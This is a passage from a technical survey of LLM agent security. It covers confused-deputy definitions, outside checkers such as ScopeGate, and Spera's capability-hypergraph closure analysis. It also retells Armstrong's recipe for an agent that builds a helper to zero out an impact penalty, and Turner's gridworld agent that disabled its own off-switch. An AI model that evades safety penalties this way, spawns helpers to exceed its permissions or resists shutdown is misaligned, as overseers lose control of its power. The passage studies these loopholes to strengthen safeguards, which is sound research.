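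It is also hard to define exactly when a deputy is confused. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), this happens when an agent uses a resource that it has permission to use but the requesting user does not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access provides the figures. Taken alone, this condition would also flag the order service, and Hardy's compiler when it writes to STAT, although both are doing what their owners want. It would miss the invoice case if the user had permission to make payments.

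In the mailing-list thread that Nicol started, Miller called the confused deputy one of many bugs in which a party has more authority than intended. This definition fits all these cases better, but it requires the operator to state what authority each party should have, which a graph of permissions does not show.

### Restricting the model from outside

Ordinary software placed between a model and its tools can restore a smaller bound on what the agent can do. To see whether agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) provide such software by default, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent has. By default, none checked whether the operator had authorised the particular values in a call, such as the recipient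 and amount of a payment, so developers had to add that check themselves.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code carried out an unauthorised change to the payout account. ScopeGate, a checking program by Mellafe Zuvic, blocked the identical call because the new account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also limits payment amounts and blocks any call that causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that received ScopeGate's reasons for blocking each call. It blocked none of the ten legitimate calls.

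These results come from the program's own author, who tested it with a limited set of attacks and did not claim to have found a vulnerability in any named product. An earlier version of ScopeGate also had a serious flaw. It accepted "not a number", a special numerical value, as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the limit did not reject it. An analyst who relies on a checking program to justify a smaller bound therefore needs to examine that program as carefully as any other deputy.

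The model must also have no influence over the operator's rules. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of them may come from a model's output, even during preparation, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for checking it. The operator could instead ask a person to approve every call, but *What Are Capabilities?*, a 2017 post on the blog Habitat Chronicles, reports that people who get such requests on ordinary computers soon learn to answer yes without thinking.

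*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found a similar gap when one agent delegates to another. Three of the four popular frameworks it examined had no way to confine an agent, and the fourth had only a partial one. The researchers built a broker, a separate program that controls what agents may do on others' behalf, and reported that it kept a hijacked agent to its assigned task. They ran the attacks on the broker themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

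In the order example, the company could disconnect the LLM agent from the database and give it a tool that accepts an order number and returns a delivery status. Then, whatever the LLM agent does, the calling agent can learn only delivery statuses from the database and can't change anything in it. The tool enforces this limit, as the old order service did, but it doesn't control what the LLM agent does with the statuses. If callers should see only their own orders, the tool must check whom each request is for, because a prompt instruction to keep customers' orders separate would again provide no guarantee.

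An agent may also create the deputy it uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks permission for an action configures and starts another agent to perform it.

Spiessens and Van Roy's model can handle any number of new parties. The analyst gives the parent access to itself and adds to the parent's description every action that any of its descendants could take. For the version with eight actions, Spiessens and Van Roy proved that the analysis can then ignore creation without missing anything. But the proof assumes that a new party starts with only the access its parent gives it. The helper in the coding-agent example breaks this assumption, because it has a network connection that the agent lacks. The analyst must therefore include the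 platform that starts the helpers as another party, along with all the access it can give them.

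## The agent that builds a helper to escape an impact penalty

A designer could try to give the agent no reason to build a helper, instead of listing everything the helper might do. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward, a numerical score. An impact penalty lowers this reward when the agent changes its surroundings too much or gains too much power. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could escape some of these penalties by building a second agent to act for it.

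### Baselines and measures

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form as U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact counts. They wanted a goal such as "filter spam" to be safe even when given to an AI powerful enough to shut down the internet.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used the same form in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and separated two choices within R. One is the baseline, the state of the world that the designer compares with the present one.

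- With a starting-state baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent any change at all. It might take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it.
- An inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so the agent has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back.
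- A stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It removes the reason to put the vase back, because the agent pays for each action only once.

The other choice is how to measure the difference from the baseline. Armstrong later compared three measures.

Twenty billion questions, from Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, describes the world by a huge list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of answers, X means that the AI was switched on and ¬X means that it was not, the penalty is the largest value, over all V, of

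|P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state x. If r(s, x) is the ease of reaching x from the present state s, and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average over all x of

max(r(s′, x) − r(s, x), 0)

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility, which replaces the list of states with a list of goals and measures how well the agent could pursue each one.

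### The attainable utility penalty

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

- s is the current state, a is the action under consideration and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
- i runs over the auxiliary goals. The designer supplies these only to measure the agent's abilities, and they need not resemble its task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward for goal i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as it could. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

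In a constructed example, an agent earns 1 point for finishing a job and can finish faster by giving itself an administrator account. The designer has chosen two auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Q if it does nothing | Q if it takes the account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control many machines | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Keep the disk empty | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total for doing nothing, which is 10 here, and multiply by a weight λ. With λ = 0.67, the default in their experiments, the agent loses 0.335 and keeps 0.665 of its point. A slower method that left both values unchanged would earn the whole point, so the agent has a reason to prefer it.

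The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could do more for almost any goal by stopping them.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. However, one version of their agent disabled its own off-switch. The formula compares acting with a single step of inaction, so it counted only one step of extra running time. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with such delayed effects by comparing what would follow if the agent then did nothing for many steps. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the one-step comparison, but applies it only to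 harmful effects.

### Building the helper

Each Q value measures what this particular agent could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal, and Armstrong's construction depends on the agent never switching.

His *Appendix*, a post on how a helper could become powerful, describes a robot agent in a long corridor. The agent earns 1 point if any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button that can only be reached by teleporting, so the agent's ability to pursue this goal depends on how near it is to a teleporter.

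Suppose reaching the red button is worth 100 points and each turn of delay reduces this by a tenth. When the robot is two moves from a teleporter, it needs three turns to walk there and jump, so the goal is worth 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. From one move away it is worth 81, and from three moves away 65.6. Armstrong left out the scaling, so the penalty for a step either way is far larger than the reward for the blue button. The robot therefore zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and gains no power, so the penalty works up to this point.

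Now suppose there are parts nearby from which the robot can assemble a helper.

1. The robot builds the helper while standing two moves from a teleporter. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so the value stays at 72.9 and it incurs no penalty.
2. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, forever. Under the stepwise baseline its penalty is then zero by definition, because its action and the comparison are the same.
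3. The helper walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

The robot earns its point, and the pair can now teleport anywhere. Building the helper is worthwhile if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer.

Armstrong then gave a general recipe for the stepwise baseline. The robot makes its plans visible to the helper and programs it to check them on the next turn only. If the robot has switched to an auxiliary goal, the helper dismantles itself. Otherwise, it pursues the robot's main reward. Qᵢ(s, build) is the value of building the helper and then switching to auxiliary goal i. The helper dismantles itself after that switch, so Qᵢ(s, build) equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every auxiliary goal and the penalty is zero. In the administrator example, the agent could give the account to a helper programmed in this way. The two values would stay at 2 and 8, and the penalty would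 fall from 5 to 0.

In the recipe, Armstrong assumes that the robot can build the helper in a single action, to separate the effect of having a helper from the effect of making one. He expected most criticism to concern the making. He answered that nobody had proved it impossible to build a helper without penalty, so a superintelligent agent would probably find a way. This argument is much weaker than the recipe itself. His toy worlds show that the loophole exists, but he did not test whether a trained agent would find it.

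### Why the baseline matters

Under the inaction baseline, the robot cannot remove its penalty by standing still, because the comparison world contains no helper. Armstrong used another gridworld to show which part of the loophole remains.

Here any robot can earn the auxiliary reward by stepping on the red button, and the agent starts eight moves away. For simplicity, the penalty applies only to increases in ability, so the agent must stay at least eight moves from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes too close to the red one, so the agent has to take a 28-turn route. A helper can use the corridor and arrive in nine turns. If each turn of delay again reduces the reward's value by a tenth, the blue button is worth 0.39 after nine turns and 0.05 after 28, so building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

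Once next to the red button, the helper could press it in one move. But the penalty depends on the agent's own measured ability, and the agent is still eight moves away. The agent avoids the penalty this way only if it gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the agent could have the button pressed on the next turn by asking, and its measured ability would rise.

The penalty also limits the helper. If the helper had to cross the red button to reach the blue one, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, and the penalty would apply. This limit is weaker than the agent's, because the helper only has to avoid pressing the red button, while the agent has to avoid becoming able to press it.

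A penalty on lost ability is harder to escape. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button itself and incurs the penalty. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the helper under its orders, but then the two together still have the ability the penalty was meant to protect.

### Armstrong's two tables

Armstrong published one table of verdicts early in his series of posts and another on 24 February 2020. Both tables give the same verdicts on whether the agent can build a helper without triggering the penalty, but beyond that they cover different questions.

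| Measure | Can the agent build a helper? | First table: is there an incentive to? | Later table: does the helper neutralise the penalty under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Depends on the baseline | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The twenty billion questions measure doesn't penalise an agent for building a helper that stands idle, because an idle robot changes none of the listed facts. But the helper doesn't let the agent escape the penalty, since any fact it changes counts as if the agent had changed it. Relative reachability penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach states, which a helper cannot hide under the inaction baseline. Attainable utility also penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, and a helper outside the agent's control can hide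 most of those gains.

In the first table, only relative reachability depends on the baseline. One reader objected that the table mixed up the effects of the baseline with those of the measure, and predicted that twenty billion questions would also fail under the stepwise baseline. Armstrong later agreed that it would. Under that baseline, a helper neutralises all three measures because the agent can stop acting. The reader also expected attainable utility to be safe under the inaction baseline, but Armstrong concluded that it mostly was not.

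Comparing longer periods of inaction, as Krakovna and colleagues do, makes the stepwise baseline stronger. The helper must be able to tell the imagined future from the real one, and it can't if the agent does nothing in both. Armstrong treated this case as equivalent to the inaction baseline.

### Turner's reply

On 27 February 2020, Alex Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and measuring the agent's ability to earn its own reward. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own task, so a penalty on that ability removes the motive. His final version was

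λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the total main reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it acts optimally, and Q(s, ∅) is the same total if it first does nothing for one step. The numerator counts only increases and leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent isn't penalized for doing its job. The denominator is how much main reward the agent expects to lose by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from vanishing when the agent is already so powerful that no single action changes its prospects much.

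This counters the trick of keeping an auxiliary ability low while the main one grows. In Armstrong's recipe, the helper dismantles itself if the agent pursues an auxiliary goal, which doesn't hinder the agent because it never intended to pursue one. But if the helper limits the agent's ability to earn its main reward, it also limits how much of that reward the agent can actually earn.

Turner's post included a further objection from Armstrong, which Turner credited to a commenter called Ofer. Doing nothing still carries no penalty, so once the helper exists, the agent can avoid all later penalties by staying idle. It can also avoid a penalty while building. Suppose building takes five turns, and the agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, but to start useful work at once if it is finished a turn late. Either way, the helper starts useful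 work on turn seven. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward at every stage, and the formula measures no gain.

Turner largely accepted this. He thought a better measure of inaction might solve the problem, since earlier objections had turned out to be fixable. He took the fact that this one was still unsolved as only weak evidence that it was harder to fix.

Armstrong argued more generally that an agent can escape any penalty based on its future options by restricting those options. It may not need a helper to do this. In the second gridworld, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight down the short corridor, because it could no longer turn toward the red button.

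These arguments concern idealised agents that calculate and maximise a formula. Turner later added a warning to his post that it is a misconception to treat reward as an agent's goal, because reward mainly shapes how a system behaves during training. An LLM agent may therefore never reason like these idealised agents. But it can still start helpers, as OpenCode does when it passes edits to agents that have the editor it lacks, and a limit that covers only the first agent won't restrict what the helpers do.

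### What a closure would add

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation as protecting "the agent's own options". Armstrong considered adding the helper's abilities to the penalty but saw no reliable way to define a helper. The helper might be a device that can only go straight ahead, or even a boulder that the agent sets rolling, and asking what a boulder could achieve with another goal makes no sense.

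A closure avoids this difficulty because it needs only a rule for what follows when the agent pushes the boulder or switches on the device. For the corridor with teleporters, an analyst might write three rules:

1. Being able to walk gives the agent access to a teleporter.
2. The parts nearby give a working helper.
3. A working helper gives access to a teleporter.

All three are mechanical, since the helper runs whatever program the agent gives it. If the designer claims that the penalty keeps the agent away from the teleporters, the analyst can test this by removing rule 1 and recomputing the closure. The closure still includes access to a teleporter, through rules 2 and 3, so the penalty has not prevented that outcome. Also removing the parts or blocking the alcoves would prevent it. The helper's promise to take itself apart makes no difference, because the closure includes whatever the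 helper could do under any conditions.

The analyst still has to know that the parts can make a robot, and a closure does not show whether the agent has any reason to build one. With all three rules in place, the set includes access to a teleporter from the start, and building the helper adds nothing to it. The set also leaves out the difference between nine turns and 28, which makes the helper worthwhile in Armstrong's second world.

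A closure also doesn't show which outcomes matter. Impact penalties were partly an attempt to avoid that question, but Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that a measure containing no information about human preferences probably cannot be useful. She recalled Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is some special kind. A closure would list "water in the pool" in either case, and the operator would have to know what was in the bucket to decide whether to block that outcome. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds in a preference by basing an AI's decisions on how much power people have.

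## Rules that need several abilities at once: the capability hypergraph of 2026

Each of the three corridor rules needs only one ability. Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional*, published in March 2026, is about conjunctive rules, such as the one in the coding-agent example that needs both the database credential and network access.

Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and reports that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Patent examiners do not assess provisional filings, which reserve a date for a later application. Much of the mathematics is older than the paper. Spera credits the theory of directed hypergraphs to Gallo and colleagues (1993), and the link between closures and logical rules to van Emden and Kowalski (1976).

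### Abilities as nodes, rules as hyperedges

In an ordinary graph, each arrow leads from one node to one other, so an arrow can show that a credential leads to a database, but not that the credential works only with a network connection. Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, whose nodes are abilities and outcomes. Each hyperedge is a propagation rule S → T that leads from one set of nodes, the tail S, to another, the head T. When an agent has everything in the tail, the hyperedge "fires" and the agent gains everything in the head.

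Adding a node called "credential and network access" to the ordinary graph would still require a conjunctive rule, because the node would have to switch on only when both of its incoming arrows are active.

The closure is the least fixed point of the rules. A set is a fixed point if applying every rule to it adds nothing, and the least fixed point is the smallest one that contains the starting abilities. If rule 5 is removed from the coding-agent example, the full set of eleven items is still a fixed point, but it includes a maintainer's approval that the agent cannot obtain. The least fixed point excludes that approval and has eight items. The calculation always ends, whereas a search of Harrison and colleagues' access matrix may not.

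### Counting the missing conditions

The simplest way to compute a closure is to recheck every rule in every round. Spera's algorithm avoids most of this work by keeping a counter for each rule.

1. Set each rule's counter to the number of abilities in its tail.
2. For each ability, list the rules that need it.
3. Put the starting abilities in a queue.
4. Take an ability from the queue and subtract 1 from the counter of every rule that needs it.
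5. If a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the queue, except any that the algorithm has already found.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the queue is empty.

With all seven rules of the coding-agent example, rules 4 and 6 start at 2 and the others at 1.

| Taken from the queue | Counters that change | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository | None | Nothing |
| Opening a pull request | Rule 1 to 0, rule 6 to 1 | Code run by the test system |
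| Posting in the team chat | Rule 5 to 0 | Maintainer's approval |
| Starting a helper | Rule 3 to 0 | Network access |
| Code run by the test system | Rule 2 to 0 | Database credential |
| Maintainer's approval | Rule 6 to 0 | Deployed code |
| Network access | Rule 4 to 1 | Nothing |
| Database credential | Rule 4 to 0 | Customer records |
| Deployed code | Rule 7 to 0 | Writing to production |
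| Customer records | None | Nothing |
| Writing to production | None | Nothing |

The algorithm takes 11 items from the queue and makes 9 subtractions. In general, with n abilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, no ability enters the queue twice and no counter goes down more than k times, so the running time is O(n + mk). In the example, n + mk is 11 + 7 × 2 = 25. This bound leaves out the time spent adding results, so a rule with many results should count as several rules.

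Even a system with 10,000 abilities and 50,000 three-condition rules would need about 160,000 such steps. A computer can do these almost instantly, but writing down the right rules takes far more work.

The algorithm treats every rule as certain. Spera suggests giving rules probabilities instead, but finds this easy to compute only if the rules fire independently, which behavioural rules often don't. Suppose an outcome needs a maintainer to approve two changes, and there is an even chance that the maintainer trusts the agent and approves both, but otherwise approves neither. Treating the approvals as independent gives the outcome a probability of one in four, when the true figure is one in two.

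### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera's central theorem is that joining two safe sets of abilities can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs three nodes and one rule. Let u₁ be a database credential, u₂ network access, and f the customer records, which are forbidden. The rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}.

- An agent with only u₁ has the closure {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. It is safe.
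- An agent with only u₂ has the closure {u₂}, and is safe for the same reason.
- Together they have u₁ and u₂, so the rule fires. The closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which includes the customer records.

This cannot happen if every rule needs just one ability, because each item in the joint closure traces back along a single chain to one starting ability, and any agent with that ability could have reached the item alone. Spera states this only for agents whose closures don't overlap, but the argument works without that condition.

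Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect, and presents the paper's contribution as applying it to AI systems built from separate parts. Testing each agent separately does not show that the agents are safe together.

The proof also assumes that the two agents pool everything. If the agent with the credential cannot pass it on or act for the other, the rule should not fire. In the take-grant example, for instance, two parties that can only put rights into a shared folder cannot exchange them. An analyst can allow for this by recording who holds each ability, with separate nodes for "agent A has the credential" and "agent B has the credential", and adding a rule for each possible transfer. The number of nodes then grows with the number of agents.

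Spera calls an unsafe set minimal if removing any one ability makes it safe. The coding-agent example has seven such sets when customer records are forbidden. One contains only the records. The other six combine one of three routes to the credential (having it, running code in the test system or opening a pull request) with one of two routes to the network (being connected or starting a helper). A group of agents is unsafe if its combined abilities include any of these sets, so Spera proposes computing the list once and checking each new group against it.

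Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, tries this on a model of a telecoms company's customer-service agents, with twelve abilities and six rules. The forbidden outcomes are changing a payment and exporting account data in bulk. According to Spera, a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe but can export the data together. The relevant rules are:

- Classifying a customer's request gives access to billing history.
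- Classifying a request and looking up the customer together give access to payment details.
- Billing history and payment details together give bulk export.

Both agents can already classify requests and look up customers, so each can reach bulk export alone. The example therefore doesn't illustrate the theorem. Spera's trace of a session shows the mistake. After the system gains those two abilities, the listed closure contains billing history and payment details but not bulk export, and the session passes as safe.

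Spera checked the starting abilities against a list of only two minimal unsafe sets, but the rules produce five: changing payments, bulk export, billing history with payment details, request classification with payment details, and request classification with customer lookup. One run of the counter algorithm would have found the problem. The error doesn't affect the three-node proof, but it shows how easily a person can miss a consequence of six rules.

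### Translating the rules into Datalog

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the model into Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from the facts and rules in a database. Rule 4 of the coding-agent example becomes:

has(credential) ∧ has(network) ⇒ has(records)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Starting abilities become facts, and a rule with several results becomes one rule per result. For each forbidden outcome f, the translation adds the rule has(f) ⇒ forbidden. A Datalog engine, the software that applies the rules, then derives "forbidden" exactly when the closure contains a forbidden outcome. The translation also works in reverse, so both forms can express the same things.

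Spera uses only the variable-free fragment of Datalog. Full Datalog would help an analyst who records which agent holds what, because one rule with variables could cover every pair of agents. Such a rule could state that if x has a credential and can message y, then y can have it too.

The translation gives analysts access to several existing database techniques:

- Why-provenance records which smallest sets of starting facts are enough to produce a result. For customer records, the answer is opening a pull request and starting a helper. For writing to production, it is opening a pull request and posting in the chat. This automates much of the method's last step, tracing unwanted outcomes back to their causes.
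- Magic sets restrict the calculation to rules that bear on a particular question. To find out whether the agent can reach customer records, an engine needs only rules 1 to 4.
- Delete and Re-derive updates the results after a change. If the company removes rule 2, the engine deletes the credential and the customer records, then restores anything it can still derive another way.

The last technique saves little when the analyst wants only a closure, because Spera's bound for updating one affected item is the same as for recomputing the whole closure. Spera claims the saving for a longer report, the "audit surface", which ranks the abilities that the agent does not yet have. The family of examples meant to show that updating this report is much faster than recomputing it doesn't prove the gap, because every ability in those examples is already in the closure, which leaves nothing to rank.

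Spera also presents a way to decide whether one agent's audit surface contains another's, and describes the problem as previously unsolved. But an earlier algorithm already computes each surface, so an analyst could compute both and compare them.

These results are theoretical, and an analyst would still have to find a suitable Datalog engine. According to *Modern Datalog lecture notes RW2025* (2025), engines interpret basic rules in broadly the same way but differ in their features, and none covers every use.

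### How common conjunctive rules are

To see how often tasks involve conjunctive rules, Spera examined 900 trajectories, which are records of the tools used in a task and their order. About 500 came from ToolBench G3 and 400 from TaskBench DAG, both public benchmarks. At least one conjunctive dependency appeared in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

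For ToolBench, a program labelled a dependency as conjunctive if the trajectory included all the tools in some set and no chain of single-tool rules could explain the result. Two people also labelled a sample of 50 by hand. The Cohen's kappa between them was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. TaskBench comes with human-verified graphs of tool dependencies, which Spera used as the labels.

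The kappa score indicates that the two people largely agreed with each other, but it doesn't measure how often the program agreed with them. The confidence interval doesn't account for labelling errors either. Spera acknowledges that the program may have systematically overcounted or undercounted, and that one team processed both datasets. A replication on two further benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, was still pending.

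Most conjunctive dependencies are harmless. In Spera's travel example, issuing an itinerary requires both flight and hotel bookings. The 42.6% figure therefore estimates how often a graph with one-to-one arrows would misdescribe a task. Spera does not claim that any of these trajectories involved a safety incident. The Datalog paper wrongly attributes the same percentage to sessions in the telecoms model.

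Spera also compared planners, programs that decide which tool to use next, on ToolBench trajectories where results arrived at different times. A workflow planner started a step before all its conditions were met in 38.2% of conjunctive cases, and a planner using one-to-one arrows did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, because it is designed to wait for every condition. It is unclear which cases these percentages cover. Spera describes 280 trajectories with results arriving at different times, but only 237 of the 500 trajectories (47.4%) contained a conjunctive dependency, so the 280 cannot all have contained one.

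### Three results that fail on small examples

Spera draws further conclusions from the closure, but small examples contradict three of them. The paper mentions an earlier correction to an efficiency claim but still states all three conclusions, and the two companion papers repeat or build on them. Readers can do the following checks by hand.

Spera defines the closure gain of a set of new abilities B, for an agent that already has A, as

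f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

Here cl means closure, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Spera claims that f is submodular, meaning that a new ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the three-node example, an agent that starts with nothing gains 1 item from the credential alone, 1 from network access alone, and 3 from both together. Network access therefore adds 1 item for an agent with nothing and 2 for an agent that has the credential, which violates submodularity. The claim is true when every rule needs only one ability, but it fails in the systems the paper is about, where rules can need several.

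This matters because Spera uses submodularity to justify a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the ability with the largest immediate gain. For submodular functions, this method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose abilities a and b give 100 outcomes, but only together, while c and d each give one outcome on their own. If the agent can have two new abilities, the greedy method picks c and d and gains 4 items, counting the abilities themselves. Picking a and b would gain 102. An operator who ranked abilities this way to find the most dangerous ones would overlook a and b.

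There is a quick method for deciding whether a given set B is minimally unsafe. It first checks that the closure of B contains something forbidden. It then removes each ability in turn, putting the previous one back, and checks that the closure of what remains contains nothing forbidden. Removing one ability at a time is enough, because removing more can only shrink the closure further. The method takes |B| + 1 runs of the counter algorithm. Spera, however, calls the problem coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method always solves it quickly.

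Spera's proof is flawed because it starts from a related problem that is also easy. The problem is to decide whether a set of items includes at least one member of every group on a list, and would miss some group if any item were removed. A program can check this by testing the whole set, then testing it again with each item removed in turn.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take exponential time. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires ten abilities, and an agent can have each of them directly or get it from either of two other abilities. There are then three choices for each of the ten, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal unsafe sets, plus one that contains only the outcome itself. This system has just 31 nodes and 21 rules. But an operator can check a new group of agents without the list, by running closure once on their combined abilities.

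Spera's third claim is that the audit surface is complete. It consists of three lists:

- Emergent capabilities are those the agent can already reach, but only with the help of a conjunctive rule.
- The near-miss frontier contains each ability that is the only one missing from some rule, provided that adding it would not lead to anything forbidden.
- A ranking shows the abilities that would safely enlarge the closure most. The user chooses how many to list.

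Contrary to the theorem, these lists can miss things that the agent could safely acquire and that aren't reachable from anything listed. Suppose an agent has no tools and nothing is forbidden. A translation tool would let it translate, and a customer list and an email account would together let it send a mass mailing. The frontier includes the translation tool but neither the customer list nor the email account, because the mailing rule has two missing conditions. A ranking of length one also shows only the translation tool, which adds two items. The lists therefore leave out the mailing and the two abilities it needs. The agent could safely acquire all three, but none is reachable from the translation tool.

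The proof assumes that a new ability can enlarge the closure only if some rule fires, but the closure also grows by the new ability itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Spera describes the frontier as every ability that would enlarge the closure. That description would include the customer list, but only because it includes every ability the agent lacks.

The omission is more serious if the company forbids mass mailings. The frontier then does not show that granting the customer list would leave the agent one ability short of sending such a mailing. In the coding-agent example, the list of emergent capabilities also omits the database credential, which the agent reaches using only rules that each require one ability. An operator who uses the audit surface should therefore read it alongside the full closure and recompute both before granting anything new.

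### When abilities do not last

Like the basic method, Spera's model assumes that abilities persist, so expiring credentials and single-use approvals cause false alarms. For example, if a maintainer's approval is good for only one of two changes, the closure still includes both. Spera contrasts this assumption with Petri nets, models in which firing a rule uses up its inputs.

Revoked access can cause the opposite error. Suppose the coding agent has already copied the database credential when the company withdraws its permission to open pull requests. The closure of its three remaining abilities has five items and omits both the credential and the customer records. But the agent still has its copy of the credential, and adding that to the starting set gives a closure of seven items, including the records.

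Spera proves that when an agent leaves a safe group, the remaining agents stay safe without a new check, even if they keep what the departing agent obtained, because the group's closure already included all of it and contained nothing forbidden. But the group can become unsafe when another agent joins. Suppose the departing agent could open pull requests and left the database credential in a shared folder, and the group was safe only because nobody had a network connection. If the next agent can start a helper, Spera's procedure checks the new agent's abilities only against those listed for the remaining agents. It finds no credential, so it admits the new agent, which can then take the credential from the folder and log in.

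To avoid this, the analyst should start each new calculation from everything in the old closure except what the operator has disabled. For example, if the operator withdraws permission to open pull requests, every copy of the database credential still works until the password is changed.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) studies coding agents that receive temporary access for one part of a task. In one test, an agent receives permission to write, uses it once and later tries to write again through the same handle, the reference that gave it access. The PORTICO system ends the access when that part of the task is finished. The comparison system leaves the old handle available, so the persistence assumption holds for it. The two systems match on task success and on every decision before PORTICO ends the access, so an operator who checked only whether the agent finished its job would see no difference.

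If access expires on a fixed schedule, an analyst can give each ability a separate node for each period, such as "credential in the morning" and "credential at night". This resembles Spiessens and Van Roy's two-party model of the caretaker. Further rules carry an ability into the next period only if it lasts that long. With hourly periods, the eleven items in the coding-agent example become 264 for one day, and the calculation is still small.

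This doesn't work if the agent's own actions end its access. Silverlock's design, for example, cuts off outside destinations once an agent has read protected data. A rule for that would have to require that the agent has not yet read the data, but Spera's rules cannot require something to be absent. Spera lists revocable capabilities among the cases the Datalog translation does not directly cover.

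## Drawing the graph from source code and tool descriptions

In the examples so far, a person wrote the inventory and rules by hand, but for many agents a program can do part of this work. Developers declare an agent's tools and partner agents in source code, and tool publishers describe their tools in text. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can turn the declarations into a graph.

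### What AgentFlow recovers

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser for Python programs built with five agent frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain with LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. In the paper's example, a research agent has a web-search tool and can hand over to an operations agent, which has an email tool. Every email needs approval, and the two agents share a memory. The code lists the email tool in the operations agent's settings and the operations agent in the research agent's settings, and the framework connects them when the program runs. Because no line of the program calls the email tool, an analyser that follows ordinary function calls would miss the route from the research agent to the email tool.

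AgentFlow records such routes in an agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools and anything else an agent can call), memories, and control policies such as approval steps. Three kinds of connection join them:

- Component connections show what belongs to each agent, such as its prompt and tools.
- Control-flow arrows lead from an agent to each tool it may call and each agent it may hand over to. If a policy guards the step, the arrow passes through the policy's node.
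- Data-flow arrows show where information may go: from a prompt to an agent, between agents, and into and out of tools and memories.

AgentFlow builds the graph in three stages.

1. It searches the code for 143 framework constructs, such as the commands that create an agent or register a tool. It traces each name back to its definition, so the entry for the email tool leads to the server's address and the approval setting. It then writes down short facts, such as "the operations agent may call the email tool".
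2. It uses these facts to connect each agent to its own prompt, model, tools and memory.
3. It connects the agents to one another through handoffs, messages and shared memories. If one agent writes to a memory and another reads from it, information can flow from the first to the second.

The graph over-approximates by including every call the program's structure permits, because nobody can predict from the code which calls the model will choose.

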